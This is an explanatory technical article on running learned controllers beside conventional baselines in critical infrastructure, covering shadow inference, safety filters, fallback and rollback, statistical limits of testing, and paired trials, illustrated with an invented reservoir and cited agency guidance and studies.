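# Redundancy patterns for AI controls in critical infrastructure: shadow inference, baseline comparison and fallback logic

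## Why a learned controller is run beside a conventional one

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the chillers of a cooling plant. Engineers have traditionally written its control logic by hand, as fixed rules or short formulas. Some operators are now trying out learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data or in simulation. A learned controller may simply recommend commands to a person, or it may have control authority, meaning that the equipment carries out its commands.

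Cybersecurity agencies and grid researchers advise operators who adopt a learned controller to keep a conventional one in place. The conventional controller is the baseline against which engineers judge the model, and usually also the fallback that takes over when the model fails. The reasons to pay for two controllers when one could run the process lie in how industrial control is built and how little a test can prove about a model.

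### Loops, setpoints and layers

Most automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the setpoint, and the controller sends a command to a pump, valve or motor. The process responds, the sensor measures again, and the loop starts over. The most common conventional controller of this kind is the PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative). Its command $u(t)$ depends on the error $e(t)$, the setpoint minus the measured value:

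$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

A PID controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes one constant for each of these three terms and can inspect them all. A neural network may have millions of weights, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them.

Take an invented drinking-water reservoir with vertical walls and a surface area of 500 m². The town draws between 50 and 300 m³ of water an hour from it, and a pump can deliver between 0 and 400 m³ an hour into it. The level has to stay between 1.0 and 4.5 m. A controller computes a new pump rate every five minutes, and a stopped pump takes ten minutes to start. With pump rate $q_p$ and demand $q_d$ in m³/h, the level changes over one five-minute step by

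$$\Delta h = \frac{q_p - q_d}{12 \cdot 500} = \frac{q_p - q_d}{6000}\ \text{metres.}$$

So the level can fall by at most 5 cm in a step (pump off, demand at 300) and rise by just under 6 cm (pump at 400, demand at 50). The process is slow, which leaves time to correct mistakes. With the pump off and demand at its peak, a full reservoir takes 5 hours and 50 minutes to drop to the lower limit, and one at 2.0 m takes 1 hour and 40 minutes.

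Two loops control the pump. The upper loop, called supervisory control, computes every five minutes how much water the pump should deliver, say 220 m³/h, and sends that figure to the lower loop as its setpoint. In the lower loop, called local control, a small controller at the pump reads a flow meter many times a minute and adjusts the motor until the flow matches the setpoint. A learned controller for the reservoir would most naturally replace the supervisory loop, sending setpoints and leaving the motor to the existing hardware.

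*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies, includes a table of AI uses at each level of the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that numbers the levels of an industrial network from field devices (0) to business systems (4 and 5). Predictive models typically work on levels 0 to 3, and large language models on the business levels. Most of the examples for levels 0 to 3 are models that warn or recommend. In the examples closest to control, lightweight models inside local controllers balance loads or help maintain a known safe state.

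Many plants also have a safety system, separate from both loops, that can shut equipment down. On the reservoir this could be a float switch slightly above 4.5 m that cuts the pump's power whatever the controllers command. It gives full protection only if it shares no sensor, power supply or software with the controllers. A shutdown system cannot replace a fallback, because all it can do is stop the pump. That prevents an overflow, but it makes things worse when the reservoir is nearly empty and the town is drawing 300 m³ an hour, because the pump then needs to keep running under a working controller.

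### What a model offers, and what tests leave open

A simple rule refills the reservoir whenever its level drops below a set mark. A learned controller can also use the weather, the day of the week and the price of electricity, and fill the reservoir on cheap power before the morning peak. Grid operators hope for similar gains. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists more accurate forecasts and faster, better-informed control-room decisions among the expected benefits. These are benefits of models that advise people. The case for giving a model authority to act rests more on complexity. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues argue that grid operation is often becoming too complex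 for a human operator to process.

Even long testing gives limited assurance that such a model is safe. Suppose each decision goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $N$ faultless decisions is $(1-p)^N$, which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is smaller than about $3/N$. The reservoir controller makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. After a full year without a bad decision, we can therefore say with the usual 95% confidence only that the model averages fewer than about three a year. Showing that it averages less than one a century would take about 300 years of faultless testing.

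A simulator can get through three hundred years in much less time, but the results depend on how accurate and complete the simulation is. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracies and tolerances of simulated grid data at around 10%, and warn that simulations tend to leave out edge cases the researcher never thought of. An event such as a burst main that triples the outflow at three in the morning may be missing from both training and testing, so a model can pass in the simulator and then fail in the plant. Learning the right physical relationships from ordinary data doesn't help much, because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, the model may still violate them in some cases.

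Even a sound test result goes out of date. A new housing estate, a factory closure or a replacement pump at the waterworks can change the data that reach the model, so that they no longer resemble the data it learned from. Engineers call this drift, and it may go unnoticed because the model itself has not changed. CISA and its partners list drift among the risks to safety and availability, and they note that changes to the production process can cause it.

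A neural network's opacity makes its failures harder to diagnose. An engineer can trace a misbehaving rule to the faulty line and say which situations it affects. But if a neural network commands a pump rate of zero at a level of 1.3 m, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the error is isolated or one of thousands like it. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times among the effects of this opacity, and leave open whether current tools for explaining model decisions are good enough for operational technology.

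A learned controller can also fail because a correct output arrives too late, and the delay often has little to do with the model. Stewart and colleagues ask engineers to count the delay along the whole path, from the sensor through the network and any message queue to the model and back out to a command. Their example is a battery that should respond within one second but whose data path takes five. The reservoir loses at most a centimetre of water during a one-minute delay. It is more serious if the model stops producing output altogether, because the last command stays in force, and that command may have been to switch the pump off.

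Stewart and colleagues add that no standard method exists for testing whether a model is safe to deploy on the grid in all scenarios. With a conventional controller in reserve, the engineer only has to show that this controller keeps the plant within its limits and takes over early enough to do so, rather than prove that the model always gives the right command. This still takes work and can go wrong, but the conventional controller and the logic that hands it control are far simpler than a neural network.

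### Four arrangements, by the authority the model has

Designs that pair a learned controller with a conventional one differ mainly in how much control authority the model gets and how quickly they respond to a bad command.

| Arrangement | The model's authority | What happens to a bad command | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow inference | None | The software records it, and the equipment never receives it | Over weeks or months, before the model gets authority |
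| Operating envelope | Limited | A safety filter changes or rejects it | Within the same decision, before the command goes out |
| Fallback | Revocable | A simpler controller, a safe state or a person takes over | Within seconds or minutes, usually from the next decision on |
| Rollback | Replaceable by version | Engineers restore an earlier version of the model | Minutes to carry out, but often days until the evidence is there |

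An example of a bad command shows the differences. The reservoir level is 1.4 m, the town is drawing 300 m³ an hour, and the pump is running, but the model's proposed command is to switch the pump off.

Under shadow inference, the conventional controller is in charge, so the pump keeps running and the model's mistaken proposal to stop it is only logged. An engineer finds the proposal the next day and has a reason to withhold authority from the model. The town is unaffected, but it also saves no electricity, because the model's proposals are not carried out.

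With an operating envelope, the model controls the plant only within a set of permitted commands and plant states. If it proposes stopping the pump when the water level does not allow it, a safety filter substitutes the nearest permitted pump rate. The model stays in control and makes another proposal five minutes later. The filter does not block commands that are permitted but foolish, so a model could fill the reservoir every day at the highest electricity price and still stay inside the envelope.

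A fallback removes the model from control. A decision module determines at each step which controller has authority. When it detects a trigger, such as the low level or a third filter correction in a row, it passes control to the conventional controller, which keeps it until a condition for the model's return is met. The hard part is timing the switch. If the pump has already stopped, it needs ten minutes to start, so a decision module that waits until the level reaches 1.0 m acts too late.

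Rollback replaces a new version of the model with an earlier one. Suppose the waterworks installs a new version, and the filter, which used to correct the model twice a month, now corrects it twice a day. Each correction works, and perhaps none triggers a fallback, but the increase shows that the new version is worse. Engineers then reinstall the old version and give it the same authority the new one had. Rollback does little against a single dangerous command, which takes effect long before anyone has seen a pattern. It also does little when the town has changed and every version is out of date.

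An operator can use all four at once, and has good reason to, because they address problems on different timescales. The filter deals with single commands, the fallback with an hour or so of poor control, the rollback with a bad release, and shadow inference with a model that should never have authority. How fast each must act depends on the plant. The reservoir leaves time to telephone an engineer. Grid operators have far less time since, as Stewart and colleagues note, a drop of 0.2 Hz in grid frequency is already a major event, and some protective decisions must be made in less than a second.

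### What agencies and lawmakers expect of operators

In their voluntary joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for instance when the model's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Every process that involves a model should have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should write the new failure states, and how to bypass or replace the model, into their existing safety and incident procedures. Before any of this, they should test on dedicated test infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop, and only after that in production. The agencies also warn that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

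The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds, and could hardly do so for dams, power grids and traffic systems at once. This leaves the hardest part to the operator, who has to decide how bad an output must be before the model is removed from control.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. Read strictly, this means a person approves each command. For the reservoir, that would be 288 approvals a day for a single pump, and the operator would probably stop reading them within a week. For fast grid functions, it is impossible. Where a model is actively updating control logic, they suggest a more workable version, which uses safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. The person then sees only a few unusual cases, but safety again depends on the thresholds,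 and on the person having kept the skill to run the plant by hand.

Stewart and colleagues make more specific engineering recommendations. Every system should have a manual override, and control should revert to a person or a conservative, rule-based backup when outputs leave their expected bounds or the model reports low confidence. No AI agent should have sole responsibility for a critical function, and the paper suggests using several models of different design or keeping the traditional control system as a backup. It describes utilities that run a "watchdog", a program that monitors the model's input data and processing time and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Human oversight should increase with the severity of an error's consequences. For example, a model that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself, while one that operates a transmission breaker should have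 human supervision.

They also recommend a gradual start. The model first runs in shadow mode for some months, then makes recommendations that people approve, and only then controls specific functions by itself. One success criterion they give as an example is that 99% of recommendations proved correct. On the reservoir, 99% means about three wrong decisions a day. Most would do no harm, because the level moves only a few centimetres in five minutes and the next decision can correct the error. But the percentage does not show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. Twelve errors in four days could all fall within one hour, and if they left the pump off at peak demand, the level would drop by 60 cm.

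They also propose rule-based checks on the model's output, which utilities can relax as trust increases. The advice to relax them is doubtful, because trust grows with every month without an incident and, as calculated above, such months are weak evidence about rare failures. Since a rule-based check takes almost no resources to run, it seems better to keep it.

Stewart and colleagues cite a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, that people often assume a model reasons as they do. An operator who assumes this will expect the model to fail in cases a colleague would find difficult, and may not be watching when it fails in an easy one. Stewart and colleagues also point utilities to NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in system operations.

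Stewart and colleagues argue that doing without AI also carries risks, and they rate these on the same criteria as the risks of a model that fails or that an attacker manipulates. For autonomous grid control, they rate the consequences of a compromised model as the highest of all and those of having no model as moderate. They rate a compromised model for fault location as moderate to high, but the lack of AI in fault detection as high, because outages may last longer and dangerous conditions such as fallen lines may go unnoticed. For predictive maintenance, both ratings are low. The ratings are qualitative judgements, and Stewart and colleagues caution that severity varies with how a utility deploys and relies on the model.

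The case for using AI has merit, but much of it compares AI with manual work, which is slow and error-prone under strain. A plant that already has a good automatic controller loses less by going without AI. A waterworks that never installs a model, for example, pays more for electricity but still supplies the town with water. Caution therefore costs such a plant considerably less. Using a fallback also costs little, since each hour under the conventional controller forfeits only that hour's savings.

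The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which is binding law, also addresses redundancy. Article 15(4) requires systems classed as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers can choose how to meet this duty, including through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when anomalies occur or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. If the system controls a reservoir that is running low, interrupting it is safe only if another controller takes over.

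A controller's high-risk status depends on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes. The entry adopted in 2024 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. That wording would seem to cover a model that decides whether a water level is dangerous, but it may not cover one that only picks the cheapest hours for pumping, even though a bad command from that model could empty the reservoir.

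The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The obligations for Annex III systems now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI embedded in products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments also clarify the scope of the rules, so whether a particular controller is covered depends on the amended text rather than the 2024 version.

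## Shadow inference, or running the model without control authority

Under shadow inference, the baseline controller runs the plant and the model's proposed commands only go into a log. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses the similar term "shadow mode" for a riskier training method, in which the model takes control wherever it predicts that it will do better than the existing controller. The equipment then carries out some of the model's commands. An operator who is offered a "shadow mode" should therefore ask whether any of the model's commands can reach the plant.

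### From the sensor to the log

At the reservoir, a program on the control network reads the water level, the flow meter, the pump's state and the baseline's latest command, and pushes copies of these values out to a separate machine that runs the model. CISA and its partners prefer this arrangement, with one-way transfer and audited intermediate storage, because the model's machine then has no standing connection into the control network. The strictest version uses a data diode, which is hardware that can transmit in only one direction.

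Next, software aligns the measurements in time. The level sensor may report once a minute, the flow meter every ten seconds and the electricity price once an hour. For the decision at 07:40, the model should get exactly the values that had arrived by 07:40. An easy mistake is to read from the plant's archive after someone has filled the gaps and corrected the bad readings, which gives the model better data in the trial than it will have in service. The gaps can be large. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) used two years of records from the full-scale Avedøre wastewater plant, in which 43% of the values were missing and the interval between readings varied from 1 to 20 minutes.

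In a shadow trial, the model has to answer within the deadline it would face in service, on the hardware it would use there. *BALLAST* (2026) shows how much the hardware matters. It describes a defence for industrial networks that keeps changing network addresses to confuse intruders. A neural network has 50 milliseconds to check whether each change would disturb the physical process. A full batch of predictions took 8.7 ms on a workstation and 6.1 ms on the graphics processor of a small industrial computer, but 165 ms on the same computer's ordinary processor and 105 ms on a Raspberry Pi. A shadow trial on the workstation alone would not have revealed these overruns. The smaller batch needed for a single decision should fit the deadline on all four processors, though for the two slow ones that is a projection.

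Finally, the software logs the time, the inputs, the proposed command, the executed command and how long the model took. CISA and its partners also want the model to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or other machine. The model's machine has no credentials for the controllers, and the network blocks all return traffic. This protects the plant but leaves part of the eventual control path untested, because the trial measures the delay from the sensor to the log, not from the model to the pump.

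### What the log reveals

Suppose the baseline at the reservoir is a simple rule that runs the pump at 400 m³/h once the level falls below 2.5 m and stops it at 4.0 m. The model has one minute to answer. Four rows from an invented log:

| Time | Level (m) | Demand (m³/h) | Executed (m³/h) | Proposed (m³/h) | Answer after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | 3.20 | 60 | 0 | 400 | 2 s | Disagreement |
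| 03:15 | 3.19 | no reading | 0 | none | none | Missing input |
| 07:40 | 2.49 | 280 | 400 | 400 | 95 s | Late answer |
| 07:45 | 2.44 | 280 | 400 | 450 | 2 s | Outside pump's limits |

At 03:15 the flow meter dropped out and the model produced nothing. The answer at 07:40 was correct but 35 seconds late. The proposal of 450 m³/h would have done no harm, since the pump's limit is 400, but it suggests that someone trained the model on the wrong pump data. All three are faults regardless of what the plant does next, and engineers can fix them before the model has any authority. A shadow trial is very good at finding such faults, which is probably the best reason to run one.

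The disagreement at 03:10 is harder to judge. The rule keeps the pump off until the level drops, while the model would fill the reservoir on cheap night power, which may be why the waterworks bought it. Engineers can sort such rows by level, hour and weather to see when the two controllers disagree. In service, the same disagreement can trigger an alarm. But to decide which controller was right, engineers need to know how the level would have changed if the pump had followed the model.

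### The states that never occur

They cannot learn this from the log, because the plant follows the baseline throughout the trial. Under the rule above, the level stays between about 2.3 and 4.1 m, so the log has no rows from outside this range.

A broken model might propose switching the pump off at every step. A five-minute stop, plus ten minutes to restart the pump, lowers the reservoir by at most 15 cm. Even from 2.3 m, no single proposal would bring the level near the 1.0 m limit. If engineers only count unsafe commands, this model can finish the trial with a count of zero. With control authority, it would lower the reservoir to its limit in about five hours of peak demand.

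Engineers would spot that model from its disagreements. A model that proposes pumping 20 m³/h too little on average is harder to catch. The shortfall in each row of the log would lower the reservoir by only a third of a centimetre. Over a day this would add up to 96 cm, unless the model reacted to the falling level and pumped more. The log doesn't show whether it would, because the baseline refilled the reservoir every time.

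Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, derives how such errors build up. Near a steady state, a model whose parameters are off by $\tilde\theta$ shifts the state of the plant by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx (I-\Phi)^{-1}\,\Lambda\,\tilde\theta$$

Here $\Lambda\tilde\theta$ is the push that the error gives the plant in one step, and $\Phi$ is the part of a deviation that remains at the next step. For a single quantity with $\Phi = 0.9$, a push of 1 cm per step builds up to 10 cm. Lippi keeps $\Phi$ below 1 and the shift within bounds by running the baseline as an inner loop beneath the neural network. If nothing corrected the reservoir's level, $\Phi$ would be 1 and the shift would keep growing. A shadow log lets engineers estimate the push but not the build-up. The formula holds only for small deviations.

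Tuning a controller on recorded states sometimes gives nearly the same result as tuning it on the states it reaches under its own control. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) tunes a single gain for robot-arm controllers by running each controller over recorded demonstrations without executing its actions. Deriving the gain from states the controllers reached themselves changed it by no more than 0.05, and the success rates were about equal. However, the test covered only one parameter, and the controllers had learned to imitate such demonstrations, so their own states should resemble the recorded ones. A waterworks buys a learned controller because it will act differently from the old one, and the more its actions differ, the less engineers can learn from the old controller's log about how the new one would perform.

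### Replaying the log in a simulator

Engineers can let the model control a simulator instead. They start the simulator from a logged state, feed in the logged demand and weather, and apply the model's commands to the simulated plant. This works well for the reservoir because its level depends only on pump rate and demand, and the town draws the same amount of water whatever the level is. The model that always switches the pump off would fail within hours of simulated time.

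Most plants are harder to simulate than a tank. In wastewater treatment, bacteria do much of the treatment, and conventional simulations need a lot of expert calibration. Simethy and colleagues instead trained a simulator on the Avedøre records so that operators could compare control plans 12 to 36 hours ahead. Its predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen were more accurate throughout that period than assuming the last reading would persist. That is a good result for data this patchy, especially as small errors compound when a simulator runs on its own output for hundreds of steps. However, predictions can only be checked against what happened, so the accuracy was measured only on plans the plant followed, and a new control model would follow different ones.

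A simulator trained on records made under a baseline can also misestimate the effects of commands. Lippi explains that the baseline reacts to disturbances, so its commands in the records are correlated with disturbances that nobody measured. Suppose a baseline pumps harder whenever the level falls, and the waterworks doesn't log demand. High pump rates then coincide with heavy demand, so the simulator will underestimate how much the pump raises the level.

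A cautious engineer therefore restricts the replay. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of cooling data in ten-minute steps, changing supply temperature and flow only slightly and within ranges already proven in operation. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) uses a learned simulator to choose among controllers, but only those in a region where the simulator has passed a prediction test over a fixed number of steps. According to the paper, this kind of simulator may never fit some controllers, however much data it gets. Both restrictions seem right to me in principle, but they rule out testing a model that departs far from the baseline.

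A simulator also becomes less accurate as the plant wears, so a digital twin, which is a simulator matched to a particular plant, has to be kept up to date. *BALLAST* reports that an emulated water-treatment plant had no violations of process limits in 50 runs with an accurate twin. It had one violation when the twin's figure for one pump's efficiency was off by 10%, and five when several kinds of wear were combined.

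### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation avoids the simulator. It uses data collected under one controller to estimate how another would have performed, by giving each logged stretch of operation a weight. Let $b(a_t \mid x_t)$ be the probability that the baseline chooses command $a_t$ in state $x_t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ the probability that the model would choose it. The weight of a stretch of $T$ steps is

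$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{b(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

With $n$ logged stretches, where stretch $i$ has weight $w_i$ and cost $C_i$ (its electricity bill, say), the estimated cost under the model is

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i$$

The evaluation weights each stretch of operation by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the baseline, so stretches that the model would have produced more often count for more. The plant responds to a given command in the same way whichever controller issued it, so its response cancels out of the ratio and the evaluation needs no model of the plant.

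This only works if the baseline sometimes issues every command that the model might issue. A fixed rule like the reservoir rule doesn't, because in any given state it issues one command with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. If the model would issue a different command, $b$ for that command is zero, and the log doesn't contain the data required by the formula. If the model is deterministic too, a stretch has weight 1 when the controllers agree on every command and weight 0 otherwise, so the only stretches that count are those in which the model would have changed nothing.

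Engineers could make the baseline random. Suppose it only switches the pump on or off, and does the opposite of its rule in 10% of decisions. Suppose also that the model disagrees with the rule on two of the twelve decisions in an hour. The chance that a logged hour matches the model throughout is

$$0.9^{10} \times 0.1^{2} \approx 0.0035$$

About one of the 336 hours in fourteen days would match, and the whole estimate would rest on that hour, which would carry a weight of 287. For a full day, the chance of a match is about $10^{-59}$. More refined estimators reduce the scatter, but they cannot make up for commands that the baseline never tried. The pump would also do the opposite of its rule about 29 times a day. Few waterworks would accept that, and it would no longer be shadow inference.

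Operators can also carry out some of the model's proposals, which produces data on how the plant responds to them. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes models that recommend chemical doses and blower speeds. An operator accepts or declines each recommendation, and the software tracks the outcomes. But operators presumably accept the recommendations that look sensible to them, so good outcomes are weak evidence about the ones they decline.

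### What fourteen clean days prove

Suppose the trial runs for 14 days and engineers find no unsafe proposal in it. At one decision every five minutes, that is 4,032 decisions. The bound of $3/N$ from the calculation on long testing, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives

$$\frac{3}{4032} \approx 0.074\%\ \text{per decision.}$$

Over a year, this bound still allows about 78 unsafe decisions. Lowering it to one a year would take three years without an unsafe proposal. The same arithmetic applies to simulator tests. *BALLAST* reports 50 runs without a violation, which is consistent with violations in up to 5.8% of runs, and it treats this bound, rather than the zero observed violations, as its main evidence on safety.

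Even a bound of 78 unsafe decisions a year is too optimistic, because the rule of three assumes independent decisions. Between 02:00 and 02:05 the level, the demand and the price hardly change, so the model gives nearly the same answer twice. If each day counts as one situation, the trial has 14 observations instead of 4,032. The bound is then 19% of days, or about 70 days a year with at least one unsafe decision. The right figure depends on how varied the two weeks were. A fortnight in May has no frost and probably no burst main. Logging a decision every minute would produce five times as many rows but cover no new conditions.

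Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if nothing is known about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it has run without failure for a time $t$, its chance of running without failure for a further time $s$ is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 14 days without a failure, a model has a 50% chance of running another 14 days without one, and about a 4% chance of running a year. Those are the odds even if the test conditions match service perfectly, which they don't in a shadow trial. Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets, such as one failure in a billion hours, which would need over 100,000 years of testing. They concluded that testing alone cannot show that a system meets such targets.

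### Published trials and costs

Published plans for shadow trials in infrastructure are easier to find than published results. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controllers of liquid cooling in data centres, plans a shadow phase after tests on a small physical cooling system. The controller would receive live sensor data but only log its decisions, for comparison with those of the existing control. According to the paper, this lets operators verify performance "without any risk". The equipment would be safe, but operators could verify only part of the performance. *BALLAST* proposes a 14-day shadow phase that ends once the model's prediction error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. Neither paper reports having run its shadow phase, so neither provides results on how many faults the phase catches or how a model behaves after passing it.

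A shadow trial can measure prediction error directly, but the model that predicts best may not control best. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (Pagadala, 2026) describes neural networks trained to control the firing rate of 64 simulated neurons. Networks with longer training predicted the next step better, with an error of 1.4 Hz against 1.6 to 1.85 Hz, but in most conditions they controlled worse. In the worst case they missed the target rate by 4.5 Hz on average, against 2.6 Hz for the networks with less training. A second experiment on new simulated populations confirmed the effect and traced it to the networks' failure to learn how strongly the neurons were responding to commands. The effect almost disappeared at high noise, and results from simulated neurons may not carry over to critical infrastructure. Still, low prediction error is a weak reason to grant a model control authority,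 although high error is a good reason to withhold it.

Shadow inference needs little computing power. In the *BALLAST* emulation, the neural network used about 5% of one processor core, and the whole defence, including its monitoring and network handling, used 52%. Copying the data also loads the control network, and engineers need time to read the disagreements. Delay is the larger cost, because the model saves no electricity while it runs in shadow. A waterworks can easily afford to lose two weeks of savings, but three years of shadowing would forfeit far more, and by then drift may have made the early results out of date. The count would also restart with any new version of the model.

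## Comparing the learned controller with its baseline

A shadow log cannot show how the plant would have responded to the model's commands. To find out, the operator has to give the model control, at least for a while, but then nobody can observe what the baseline would have done in those hours. A claimed saving is therefore always the difference between a measured bill and an estimated one, and its reliability depends mostly on the estimate.

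### Last year's records

The easiest way to estimate the model's savings is to compare costs with records from before it was installed. If the waterworks paid €3,300 for pumping last June and €3,000 this June, its costs fell by 9%, but some or all of that drop may be due to cheaper electricity or to wet weather, which reduces garden watering. Engineers can correct for this by fitting a formula to the old records that predicts the baseline's cost from demand, weather and price. They then enter this year's values to estimate what the baseline would have cost this June.

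The correction covers only what someone recorded, and the plant itself also changes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes several such changes in cooling plants. Scale and dirt slowly make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensor readings drift for months and then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. If a chiller is cleaned in the month the model goes live, a historical comparison includes the gain from cleaning in the model's measured effect.

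Such coincidences are likely because operators often overhaul a system when they install a learned controller. Luo and colleagues had the conventional controllers tuned before their trial, as part of preparing the buildings for AI. Using records from before that overhaul as the baseline would have made the learned controller look better than it was.

### Taking turns

If the two controllers take turns, they run in the same season, on the same equipment and with most of the same equipment faults. On the reservoir, the model could run the pump one day and the rule the next. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller runs once on each day of the week every fortnight. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair of days also guards against patterns nobody has thought of.

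The main new problem is carry-over, meaning that one controller starts from the state the other left behind. Suppose the town draws an average of 150 m³ an hour, or 3,600 m³ a day, and the controllers change over at six each morning. The model hands over the reservoir at 4.0 m, having just filled it on night power, and the rule hands it back a day later at 2.5 m. The difference is 750 m³ of water, which the model pumps but the town uses on the rule's day. The model therefore pumps 4,350 m³ on its days, and the rule pumps 2,850 m³ on its own. Even if both paid the same price per cubic metre, the model would look 53% more expensive.

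Dropping the first hours after each handover works when the effect fades quickly. Here, average demand takes five hours to use up the extra water, so dropping two hours would not be enough. Dividing each day's cost by the volume pumped is better. Longer turns also dilute carry-over, but they yield fewer comparisons and give the weather more time to change between turns.

Engineers also have to decide which controller's record should include the cost of a fallback. If the model lets the level fall to 1.2 m by late afternoon, and the rule takes over and refills at the evening price, that cost belongs in the model's record for the day. Charging it to the rule, or leaving the day out, would improve the model's record by removing its worst results.

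An operator with several identical plants can run the learned controller and its baseline at the same time instead of alternating between them. *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, by Langner, Kovačević and colleagues, compared advanced heating controllers in three identical buildings. When such buildings run side by side, they have the same weather, and no controller starts from conditions that another left behind. However, occupants may still differ, and few waterworks have three identical reservoirs.

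### Cheaper, and not less safe

Let $c^{b}_i$ and $c^{m}_i$ be the cost per 1,000 m³ under the baseline and the model in pair $i$ of neighbouring days. The paired difference is $d_i = c^{b}_i - c^{m}_i$. Pairing removes whatever the two days have in common, such as the season. With $n$ pairs, a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% confidence interval for the true saving is

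$$\bar d \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is a factor from statistical tables that grows when there are few pairs. Suppose the baseline costs €30 per 1,000 m³, and 20 pairs show a mean saving of €2.40 with a standard deviation of €4.00. The factor is 2.09, and the interval runs from €0.53 to €4.27. It excludes zero, so the model is cheaper, but the saving could be anything from 2% to 14%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many pairs.

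On safety, the model need not beat the baseline, but it must not be much worse. Finding "no significant difference" does not establish that, because a short enough trial finds no significant difference between almost any two controllers. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the model. Before the trial, engineers fix a margin $\delta$, the largest deterioration they would accept. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the model does worse than the baseline in pair $i$. The model passes only if

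$$\bar g + t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt n} < \delta$$

For the reservoir, $g_i$ could be how much lower the daily minimum level is under the model than under the rule. The rule never lets the level fall much below 2.3 m, which leaves 2 hours and 10 minutes before the level reaches the lower limit if the pump fails at peak demand. A margin of 30 cm would shorten that time by half an hour. If the minimum is 12 cm lower on average under the model, with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the left-hand side is 24 cm after 20 pairs and the model passes. After five pairs with the same mean and standard deviation, it is 41 cm and the model fails.

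Engineers must base the margin on the plant, in this case on how long a repair takes, and set it before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose a margin that any model would pass. They should also count days rather than hours as independent observations, because neighbouring hours, like neighbouring decisions in a shadow log, are not independent.

### Two cooling plants, three months each

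Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, alternated between a learned controller, BCOOLER, and a baseline, Trane's rule-based controller, at two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One plant served several university campus buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER uses an algorithm similar to the one used to cool Google's data centres. Every five minutes it searches up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints and on-off commands, discards those it predicts would break a limit, and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of decisions it instead tries a promising but uncertain combination to produce data for the next round of training.

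The controllers changed over daily for three months at each plant. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after every handover. They then sorted the remaining hours into buckets by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within the same bucket. If $\bar E^{b}_k$ and $\bar E^{m}_k$ are the average hourly energy use of baseline and model in bucket $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of time spent there, the overall difference is

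$$\sum_k w_k\left(\bar E^{b}_k - \bar E^{m}_k\right)$$

A hot afternoon on a day when the baseline was running doesn't count against it. The savings were about 9% at one plant and 13% at the other.

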